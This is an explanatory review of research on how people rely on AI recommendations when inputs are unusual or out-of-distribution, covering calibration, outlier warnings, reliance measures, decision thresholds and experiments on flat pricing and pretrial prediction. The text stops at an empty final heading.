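# How People Respond to AI Recommendations on Unusual Inputs

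## Unusual inputs, signals of atypicality and measures of reliance

Many AI systems make recommendations, such as a diagnosis, a price or a label for an image, and a person decides whether to follow them. These systems learn from past cases and tend to make more mistakes on cases unlike those. People could compensate by relying on the system less when a case is unusual. Researchers have studied, mostly through experiments, whether people do this on their own or when given some kind of warning.

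Take a flat in New York. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate flat prices with the help of a simple model of sales on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, then subtracts $260,000. One flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the model's price was

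3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The model would value the same flat with one bathroom at $816,000, so it adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom household would hardly use. The researchers invented the flat, so it has no sale price for comparison, but they designed it so that the model's estimate would be too high. A sensible person would lower the estimate, but only if they noticed the layout and realised that the model handles it badly.

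### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and atypical inputs

An *in-distribution* input comes from the same population as the system's training data, and an *out-of-distribution* input comes from a different one. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, pointed out that earlier experiments typically split one dataset at random, trained the AI on one part and tested people and AI on the other. Every test case was therefore in-distribution, which shows the AI at its best. In a task about reoffending, researchers could create out-of-distribution cases by training the AI on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

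Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, gives the standard definition of *covariate shift* as a change in the features x between two populations, P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), with no change in how the right answer y depends on them, P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x). For example, more large flats come onto the market, but a flat with given features still sells for the same price. In *concept drift*, the flats stay the same and the prices change. Most real shifts involve some of both. A person checking the model may notice an unusual flat, but after a general rise in prices every flat looks ordinary, even though the model is out of date on all of them.

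An *atypical* input is one with rare features or a rare combination of features, whatever population it comes from. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, score the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(X = x | Y = y).

The score is high if x is improbable even in the category where it would be least surprising. Atypical inputs can still be in-distribution. Penguins, for example, are atypical birds, but a collection of bird photographs may well contain a few. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which came from the same sales records as the ordinary flats.

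### Why models err more on them

A model fits its rule to its training cases, and the rule can be badly wrong on cases unlike them without any training case revealing the error. For example, a formula that adds a fixed amount to a home's price for each bathroom works well enough when the number of bathrooms is in proportion to the number of bedrooms. It fails for a home with three bathrooms and one bedroom because it doesn't account for that ratio.

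Image classifiers can make mistakes by relying on *shortcuts*. In Groh's example, training photographs rarely show a cow on a sandy beach, so a model can do well in training by classifying hoofed animals on sand as camels and those on grass as cows. Errors can also arise when the training data include the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical screening tool that is trained on patients during a dengue outbreak and afterwards identifies dengue too often in people with influenza or a cold.

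Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted test inputs by atypicality, for image classifiers and for language models that classify text, and found that accuracy fell as atypicality rose. The models' confidence did not fall enough to match, so among predictions made with similar confidence, those on atypical inputs were right less often. The models were small by present standards, and the size of this gap may not carry over to current ones. The researchers also proved that in a simple statistical classifier, overconfidence grows with atypicality, and grows faster when training data are scarce.

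A shift in the data can lower a model's scores even when people can't see it. Groh describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, by closely following the original procedures. Existing models scored 3% to 15% lower on the new sets, although the pictures showed no obvious change in content.

### Unusual, uncertain and wrong

It is easy to run these three properties together, since they often occur together. But each can occur without the others.

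A classifier may correctly label a photograph of a penguin as a bird, with high confidence, even though the input is unusual.

A model can be uncertain about an input that isn't unusual, such as a photograph that shows several objects when the model must name one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that image models were much less certain about such pictures than about others from the same collection. The pictures are still in-distribution, and the model's first choice may be a good answer.

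In the flat experiments, the model underpriced a flat with an ordinary layout by $560,000. The flat had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,970,000. Nothing in the layout would have made a buyer suspicious of the price, and the model gave only a number, with no indication that it might be wrong.

Unusual inputs are a problem when a model answers them wrongly with high confidence, which is common. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Neither label is right, but the classifier may still choose one with high confidence because the features it uses to tell cats from dogs happen to favour that label. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, using a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary images would pass. On average, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images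 passed too.

### Cues that a case is unusual

A *signal of atypicality*, or cue, is anything from which a person could tell that the case is unusual. The simplest is visible oddness, such as a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom. How much this helps depends on what the person knows. Most adults know roughly what flats look like, but few could tell that a scan came from a different make of machine.

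An *outlier warning* is a message that a particular case has features that are unusual or outside the training data. In one version of the flat experiment, a line of red text pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a second line asked people to consider it. The researchers knew which flats were odd because they had created them. A working system would need a detector, and detectors miss some unusual cases. Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard method to flag pictures of dogs as outside the training data. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because training had never required the model to distinguish dogs from cats. Experiments with hand-placed warnings therefore measure how people respond to better warnings than many systems could give.

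Confidence displays describe the answer more than the input. A display can be a percentage or a *prediction set*, which is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The list grows longer when the system is less certain. A chatbot can also hedge with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026). These displays are useful only to the extent that the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that calibration is worst on atypical inputs, where a person would most want to rely on the stated confidence.

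A general disclaimer appears with every answer, so it carries no information about which answers to doubt. It can help people separate good advice from bad only if it prompts them to check answers themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that compared such a disclaimer with highlighting that changed from answer to answer, marking the words about which a language model was uncertain.

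Finally, people may be taught beforehand, through a description or practice with feedback, what sort of case the system gets wrong. Nothing has to appear on the screen when they decide, but they must remember the lesson and recognise such a case when they see one.

### Measures of reliance

*Uptake* is the share of recommendations that a person follows in their final answer. *Overreliance* means following a recommendation that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. *Discrimination* is the uptake of right recommendations minus the uptake of wrong ones. Someone who follows 85% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 25 percentage points.

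A person who agrees with an AI has not necessarily relied on it, because they may have reached the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore collect a first answer before showing the advice, and some count only the cases in which the two differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used this sequence. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Uptake would look far higher if cases of initial agreement were also counted, so percentages from experiments that count cases differently are not directly comparable.

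For numerical estimates the usual measure is *weight of advice*:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's figure and u₂ is the final estimate. Suppose someone first values the three-bathroom flat at $900,000, sees the model's price, rounded to $1,500,000, and settles on $1,050,000. The person has moved $150,000 of the $600,000 between the first estimate and the model's price, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it entirely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's. It also doesn't distinguish direction, so a move down to $750,000 would score 0.25 as well. A low weight is desirable on this flat, but it made estimates worse on ordinary flats, where the model was on average more accurate than the people using it.

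The same caution applies to uptake. Suppose that a warning cuts uptake of wrong advice from 60% to 45%, while uptake of right advice falls from 85% to 70%. The warning would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance, even though uptake of right advice fell just as much.

| | Uptake of right advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
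| Warning that lowers all uptake | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Warning that helps people reject errors | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

The warning in the middle row made people more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at judging when to follow it. Only the warning in the bottom row improved that judgment. To distinguish these effects, an experiment must report how often people followed the AI's correct advice, and not all experiments do. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance directly and eight measured underreliance directly, though some of the others used related measures based on participants' initial answers.

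More elaborate measures make the same distinction. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which gives one number, d′, for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and another for the general inclination to accept advice. In the example above, the warning that lowers all uptake also lowers d′ from about 0.78 to 0.65, so discrimination gets slightly worse by this measure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead use the payoff from decisions. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions for it. The person's shortfall in payoff is the *discrimination loss*. A separate quantity, the *reliance loss*, measures what the person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom overall.

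In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases that people handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment found no measurable difference in how explanations affected people's uptake of right and wrong advice, so it gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

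A fall in overall uptake on unusual inputs is weak evidence that people noticed anything unusual, because uptake can also fall when the AI is right less often. Suppose people follow 85% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, whether or not the input is unusual. If the AI is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, overall uptake will be 82.5% on ordinary cases and 72.5% on unusual ones. Uptake is ten points lower on unusual cases even though people respond to right and wrong advice in the same way on both kinds of input.

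Whether a warning reduces errors depends on how often the advice is right as well as on discrimination, and right and wrong advice are rarely equally common. In 100 cases that carry the warning from the middle row of the table, with right advice on 80 of them, the warning would stop people from following three wrong recommendations and 12 right ones. If most of the advice had been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have prevented more errors than it caused.

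## When a warning should change what a person does

A sign that a case is unusual is a reason to think the AI more likely to be wrong. It isn't yet a reason to reject the AI's advice, because the person may also be more likely to be wrong. If every mistake costs the same and working out an answer alone takes no effort, a person should drop the advice only when

P(person right | cue) > P(AI right | cue).

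Both probabilities refer to cases that carry the cue. Knowing only that, across all cases, the AI is right 87% of the time and the person alone is right 70% of the time isn't enough to decide.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 55% of unusual ones, and 10% of cases are unusual. A person working alone is right on 70% of both kinds. In 1,000 cases, someone who always follows the AI gets 810 of the 900 ordinary cases right and 55 of the 100 unusual ones, for a total of 865, or 86.5%.

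If a flag marks every unusual case and no others, a person can obey it by setting aside the AI's advice on marked cases and giving their own answer. They still get 810 ordinary cases right and now get 70 unusual ones right, so their accuracy rises to 88%. The gain is only 1.5 points because unusual cases are rare and the person is only 15 points more accurate than the AI on them.

A more realistic flag might catch 80% of unusual cases but also mark 20% of ordinary ones. Because ordinary cases are nine times as common, the flag would mark 180 ordinary cases and 80 unusual ones out of every 1,000 cases. The AI is right on about 79% of the flagged cases (162 ordinary and 44 unusual), while the person would be right on 70%. If the person used their own judgment on every flagged case, they would prevent 12 mistakes on unusual cases but add 36 on ordinary ones. Accuracy would fall to 84.1%, so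 the person would do better to ignore the flag.

| What the person does | Right answers in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 865 |
| Gives their own answer whenever a perfect flag appears | 880 |
| Gives their own answer whenever the imperfect flag appears | 841 |
| Checks the cases that the imperfect flag marks, and gives their own answer only on the unusual ones | 877 |

The last row shows a better use of the imperfect flag. If people can recognise a false alarm when they look at the case, the flag only needs to make them look. Otherwise, its false-alarm rate has to be low. With 80 unusual cases marked, obeying the flag helps only if it marks fewer than 60 of the 900 ordinary cases, a false-alarm rate below 6.7%. This threshold doesn't depend on people growing tired of false alarms, an effect researchers have looked for in simulators and workplaces.

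The same flag can be worth obeying where unusual cases are more common. If 40% of cases were unusual, as might happen when a hospital installs a system trained on very different patients, always following the AI would give 76% accuracy and obeying the imperfect flag would give 78.4%. Obeying the flag improves accuracy once more than 25% of cases are unusual. It can also be worthwhile below that level if mistakes on unusual cases are more harmful. In the original example, obeying the flag prevents 12 mistakes on unusual cases but adds 36 on ordinary ones, so it reduces total harm if a mistake on an unusual case does more than three times as much harm as one on an ordinary case.

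### When the person also does worse

The example assumed that people are as accurate on unusual cases as on ordinary ones. This may be too generous, since whatever makes a case hard for the AI may also make it hard for a person. If the person's accuracy on unusual cases falls to 50%, someone who obeys the perfect flag gets 860 cases right, while someone who always follows the AI gets 865. The person should therefore follow the AI even on flagged cases, although the flag is never wrong and the AI is much less accurate on those cases than on ordinary ones.

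Some evidence suggests that people and AI systems tend to get the same cases wrong. Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to simulate an arrangement in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When it was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The cases the AI got wrong were not necessarily unusual, but they are the ones where a warning would have to help, and an unaided second opinion was little use on them. The arrangement still beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, largely because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person usually sided with it when it was.

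A person's accuracy also changes from hour to hour. Some AI systems hand difficult cases to a human, and most of these systems treat the human as equally reliable at all times. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that this overlooks fatigue and bias. Their method uses the human's recent record to decide whether the human or the AI should take the next case.

### Trusting the advice less without rejecting it

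Few people obey or ignore a warning completely. More often they become somewhat less willing to follow the advice, and it is possible to work out when that helps. For tasks with two possible answers, Berger and colleagues write the accuracy of a person with AI advice as

p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − F) + (1 − p_H)p_AI·H.

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracy of the person and of the AI. H is the share of right advice that people adopt when it contradicts their first answer, and F is the same share for wrong advice. If a warning lowers H and F by the same amount δ, accuracy changes by

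δ(p_H − p_AI).

Such a warning improves people's decisions exactly when they are more accurate than the AI on the cases that carry it. If the warning lowers how often people follow the AI by 15 percentage points, their accuracy rises by about 2.3 points on the unusual cases in the example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 55%. Their accuracy falls by about 1.4 points on the cases that the imperfect flag marks, because the AI is more accurate than they are on those cases overall.

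With numerical estimates a person can also settle somewhere between the two figures. If both estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight of advice is

σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_AI²),

where σ_H and σ_AI are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the model's errors. Someone who is typically off by $200,000 should give a weight of 0.8 to a model that is typically off by $100,000. If the model's typical error on unusual flats is $300,000, the weight should fall to about 0.3.

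The three-bathroom flat doesn't fit this formula, because the model's price for it is clearly too high rather than equally likely to be too high or too low. If a person's first estimate was even higher than the model's, merely trusting the model less would leave them further from a sensible price, because they would stay closer to their own estimate.

### The cost of working it out alone

Working out an answer takes time and attention, and a rational person will count that cost. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, derived a threshold of AI confidence above which a person should accept a recommendation and below which they should solve the task themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a slightly more general version. The person accepts the advice if

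P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where γ is the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. With a reward and a penalty of 1 each and an effort cost of 0.3, the threshold for a person who is right 70% of the time is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. That person loses nothing by following the AI on unusual cases, even when a perfect flag marks them. Raise the penalty to 9 and the threshold becomes 0.67, so they should do the work themselves.

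Some of what looks like blind faith in an AI could therefore be a reasonable response to how an employer pays people. Holstein and colleagues proposed a bonus for correct answers that people reach independently, and tested it with 180 people who labelled distorted photographs. Offering the bonus only for photographs on which the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When the bonus applied to every photograph, some people sacrificed accuracy to earn it.

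The threshold is reliable only if the numbers used to calculate it are accurate. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the person is equally accurate on every case and takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. Both assumptions are least likely to hold on unusual inputs, where stated confidence tends to be too high.

### Separating two kinds of mistake

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following advice that turns out to be right and rejecting advice that turns out to be wrong. The 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis still uses a definition of this kind. But people don't know the outcome when they decide. If an AI is right in nine out of ten similar cases, a person who follows it has decided sensibly even in the tenth case, when it is wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same objection and says that any definition must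 allow for how little the person knew at the time.

Guo and colleagues add that the outcome definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. If people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by always following it, which suggests they rely on it too little. But most of their mistakes may still have come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

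Their own framework looks only at cases where the person's answer differs from the AI's. The *reliance level* is the share of those cases in which the final answer is the AI's. The framework then compares four expected payoffs:

- R₀ is the payoff from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- R is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who picks between the two answers case by case, using everything visible at the time.
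- Rᵐ is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but may choose on which cases.
- B is the payoff that the real person achieves.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that a person and an AI can gain by combining their answers in this way. The two losses are measured against it:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

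The worked example has two possible answers, a perfect flag, and errors by the person and the AI that are independent within each kind of case. In 1,000 cases, the person and the AI disagree on 306 ordinary ones and 48 unusual ones. The ideal decision-maker overrides the AI on those 48 and gets 880 cases right, so R is 880, compared with 865 for R₀.

Someone who ignores the flag and always follows the AI gets 865 right, 15 fewer than the ideal decision-maker. No one who always follows the AI could do better, so the whole shortfall is reliance loss. Another person overrides the AI on 48 disagreements, as many as the ideal decision-maker does, but picks them at random. That person gets about 843 right, and the shortfall of 37 is all discrimination loss. A warning that makes the first person more sceptical without helping them tell when the AI is wrong could lower their score to about 843.

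Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. They fell short of the ideal mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering their judgments, so no warning could have improved much on simply following the AI.

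In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it at a more suitable rate than those who saw it straight away, so their reliance loss was lower. But they were no better at choosing when to follow it, and their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

These results depend on estimating what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard when no two cases are alike. For their main estimate, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's data as the full truth about each case, which overstates what the ideal decision-maker could have known and so exaggerates discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply directly to the prices of flats, where people can settle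 on a figure in between.

### Showing, withholding and escalating advice

A designer who can detect unusual cases doesn't have to put a warning on them. The system could withhold its advice, or send the case to an expert. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing information on a case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the expected loss when people decide without it and r₁ the expected loss when they decide with it. They prove that the best policy shows the information only where this value is positive and, if showing it is costly, above a threshold set by the budget. If people would be wrong on 30% of some group of unusual cases without advice and on 35% with it, the system should keep quiet. The AI's own accuracy isn't enough to calculate these figures. They depend on what people do with the advice, so someone has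 to collect decisions made with and without it, and a policy built on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the advice at all.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates this kind of response for fact-checking. Its central quantity, V(x), is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. An ideal reasoner could match the AI's accuracy by following it, so their V(x) would never be lower than that. For the study's 1,501 participants, who saw assessments from the language model GPT-4o, V(x) was lower than the AI's accuracy whenever the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time.

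The researchers used these figures to predict the accuracy of several arrangements. Showing people the AI's assessment of every statement would give 73.5%. Letting the AI decide when it was confident, and leaving the rest to people who could see its assessment, would give 75.1%. Hiding the assessment from those people would lower accuracy by only 0.3 points. In a second experiment, accuracy was within 1.6 points of every prediction.

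This arrangement removes human review when the AI is confident, so it is safe only if that confidence is justified. If a classifier were confident but wrong about an unusual input, its wrong answer would go through unchecked. Agarwal and colleagues ruled this problem out by design, because they recalibrated the AI on statements from the same collection that they used in the experiment.

Rules for when an AI should hand a case to an expert can also fail on unusual inputs. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested several such rules with AI that looked for glaucoma in photographs of the eye. After they added noise to the images, one system that had learned when to call in an expert handed over images it would have classified correctly and kept ones it got wrong. Some methods based on the model's uncertainty still worked.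 On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, every system classified so badly that comparing their hand-over rules would have been pointless.

Advice can do harm even when the person reasons perfectly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, consider a doctor deciding, after seeing an AI's advice, whether to pay for further tests. The advice may convince the doctor that more tests aren't worth the cost, when without it the doctor would have ordered them and learned something the AI didn't know. The doctor saves the cost of the tests but makes worse decisions on average. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen with only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, but can with three. In Yang (2025), *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, the advice determines whether a person opens a costly review, and the person and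 the AI together can again do worse than the better of the two alone, even if everyone is rational.

If a doctor and an AI have both looked at the same test result, a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent will count that result twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this double counting can make decisions worse even when the advice is informative. If the overlap in evidence is moderate, it is best to withhold a weak AI's advice until the AI improves. In an unusual case, a misleading feature could lead both to the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make the doctor more confident in it.

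A warning also affects the cases that don't carry it. McLaughlin and Spiess (*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, 2024) model an algorithm that can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. They stress that people's response to any one message depends on the whole rule that produces the messages. In the worked example, the AI is right on 89% of the cases that the imperfect flag leaves unmarked, compared with 86.5% of all cases, so people would be justified in trusting it a little more when no flag appears. But if they trusted it much more, they would stop looking for the 20 unusual cases that the flag misses.

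Some designers would go further and withhold advice on familiar cases to keep people alert for the difficult ones. *When not to help* (2025) simulated such a policy, which led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The simulation assumes that frequent advice makes people less engaged, so it can't test whether that is true.

### Four steps from cue to decision

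People may not act on a cue even when they should. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, describe how a warning must pass through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation before it changes behaviour, and can fail at any of these stages. A cue about an AI's advice must pass through four similar stages.

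A warning can change what people do only if they notice it. People usually notice a line of red text the first time it appears, but they can easily overlook a strange combination of numbers in a table.

To act on a warning, a person must understand it as a reason to doubt the advice. A buyer who reads that a flat has an unusual layout may take this as a remark about the flat rather than the advice. They may even find it reassuring, assuming that a system able to spot the unusual layout has already allowed for it.

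Next, they need a usable alternative, such as their own answer, a colleague's opinion, another test, or a rough idea of how far the model is off and in which direction. A person who doesn't know what flats cost in Manhattan can understand the warning and still have nothing better to use than the model's estimate.

Finally, the person must act on their own judgment. Someone may doubt the advice and have a better answer, but follow the AI anyway because checking takes too long or because a manager will blame them for overriding it. Researchers have tested causes like these in separate experiments.

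If 80% of the people who reach each step pass it, only 41% pass all four. The perfect flag in the worked example would then raise accuracy from 86.5% to about 87.1%, instead of 88%.

### What theory cannot settle

The rule at the start of this section depends on how accurate the person and the AI each are on cases with the cue. Theory cannot predict these accuracies, which differ between a radiologist and a first-time flat buyer, and between a detector that flags one ordinary case in a hundred and one that flags one in five. It also cannot predict how people will react to a cue, including whether they will become careless on cases without one, or at which of the four steps most cues will fail.

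People who ignore a warning are hard to judge, because they may not have seen it, or they may have realised that they couldn't improve on the AI's answer. To find out whether they were right to ignore it, an experiment has to measure how well people do on the same unusual cases without the AI.

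## Experiments in which the unusual input is visible but not pointed out

Four studies measured people's accuracy with and without an AI's advice. In each, the advice was often wrong on certain cases, and people were left to notice the problem themselves. They could usually see what made these cases different, such as a defendant's age or the number of bathrooms in a flat, but no message pointed it out.

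### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu and colleagues used three prediction tasks, each with 1,296 participants recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online jobs. In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the biography task, they read a short online biography and picked the person's profession from a list of five.

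To create a shift, the researchers split each dataset by a single feature, trained a simple model on one part and tested it on both. They looked for a split that made the model much less accurate on the part it hadn't seen. Splitting by age or biography length did this, but splitting by gender made little difference. They therefore trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model only on texts of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the out-of-distribution cases.

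Each participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases, which the researchers drew at random from pools of 180 of each kind. Participants could see how old a defendant was, but they didn't know that the model had learned only from older people. There were six groups. Three saw the AI's predictions during the test, with coloured highlights showing which features mattered. Two saw such predictions only while practising, and one worked entirely without AI. That last group shows how accurate people are alone:

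| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | Aged 25 or over | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 points |
| Pretrial | Under 25 (out-of-distribution) | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 points |
| Reoffending | Aged 26 or over | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 points |
| Reoffending | Under 26 (out-of-distribution) | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 points |
| Biography | 281 characters or more | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 points |
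| Biography | Under 281 characters (out-of-distribution) | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 points |

On younger defendants, people and the AI were about equally accurate, and neither did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. General scepticism would therefore have gained people almost nothing. By the formula in the previous section, a cue that made them 10 percentage points less willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, would change their accuracy by less than a fifth of a point. People could improve only by telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. On short biographies, the AI had lost much of its lead but was still well ahead of people, so anyone who couldn't tell when it was wrong should have kept following it.

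In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often when the defendant was young. In the biography task, they agreed with it more often when the text was short, but by less than four points and usually by no more than two.

Agreement in the first result fell even in the group that never saw any of the AI's predictions. People and the model came to different conclusions about young defendants more often, and that alone could account for much of the fall, without any healthy suspicion of the AI. In the reoffending task, the fall was statistically significant in all three groups that did not see the AI's predictions, but in only one of the three that did. If people had been growing wary of the advice, we would expect a clearer fall in the groups that saw it.

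The small rise on short biographies is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the AI because short biographies contained too little information. But people working alone were about five points more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. They also matched the AI's correct answers more often on short biographies, without having seen those answers, so the rise may have had little to do with trust in the advice.

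In the pretrial task, people agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when the defendant was young. But the five groups that had seen the AI at some stage also agreed with fewer of its right predictions. In the reoffending task, agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three of the six groups, and agreement with right ones did not change significantly.

There is some sign that people distinguished correct from incorrect predictions better in the unusual cases. With older defendants, people tended to agree with the AI slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. With younger defendants, the pattern was mostly reversed. But again, this appeared among people who did not see the advice. Only one of the three groups that saw the advice agreed significantly more often with correct predictions than with incorrect ones about young defendants in both tasks.

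The clearest evidence about reliance comes from comparing people who could see the AI's predictions with people who couldn't, on the same out-of-distribution cases. In all three tasks, those who saw the predictions generally agreed with more of the AI's errors, so the advice still led people to wrong answers on the cases the model handled worst. In the tasks about defendants, it also led them to enough right answers to compensate, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

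In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people using the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone on out-of-distribution cases, contrary to the researchers' hopes. On younger defendants, some groups scored slightly higher than the AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On short biographies, every group did significantly worse than the AI. The gap between the AI and the people using it narrowed in all three tasks, but some narrowing was inevitable once the AI became less accurate.

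A smaller pilot study suggests that people were reacting to the AI's reasons. Fifteen people at the University of Colorado Boulder talked aloud as they made their decisions, and they tended to disagree with the AI when its reasons clashed with their own ideas. One thought a drug offence was too minor to count against a defendant. Another couldn't see why the model took a violent offence as a sign that someone would comply with the terms of release. Neither objection concerned how far the case was from the training data. A 23-year-old defendant does not seem unusual to most people, so a shift that badly hurt the model's performance may have given them no reason to pause.

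### A flat with too many bathrooms

Most adults can see that two bathrooms are a lot for a one-bedroom flat, so the flat experiments come closer to testing whether people respond to something they recognise as odd.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran their first three experiments with 1,250, 750 and 1,000 people, again from Mechanical Turk. In the first, participants practised on ten flats, seeing the model's price, making their own estimate and then learning the real price. They then priced twelve more without feedback. The first ten of these were ordinary, and the last two were the real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms and the invented flat with three bathrooms. The odd flats came last because people often trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, which could have affected their estimates for the ordinary flats. A separate group priced all the flats without a model.

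On the ordinary flats, people with the model made smaller errors than people without it, but they would have done even better by copying its answers.

The result for the two-bathroom flat was the opposite. The flat had sold for $649,000, and the simpler version of the model priced it at $1,190,000. People who saw the model's price came closer to the sale price than the model did, but not as close as people who had no model. They evidently corrected for some of the model's mistake, but not enough to undo the harm of seeing its price. On the three-bathroom flat, people with the model again gave higher prices than people without it.

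The practice round may have made the correction harder. The model had overpriced some of the practice flats, but never by more than $250,000, whereas it overpriced the two-bathroom flat by $541,000. Someone who allowed for the largest overestimate they had seen in practice would still have priced the flat much too high.

In the second experiment, the researchers divided all the prices by ten, bringing them close to typical American house prices, to check whether Manhattan's unfamiliar prices had caused the failure. The results were nearly the same, so unfamiliar prices don't explain it. The model again helped on ordinary flats, but people did better without it on the two-bathroom flat.

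People noticed that the layout was odd but had no way to turn that into a number. They had reached the third step described in the previous section, where a person needs a usable alternative to the advice. People without a model started from their own idea of the price and got closer to the true price, so participants did have relevant knowledge, but those with the model seem to have used it less.

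### Poor photographs and undecided models

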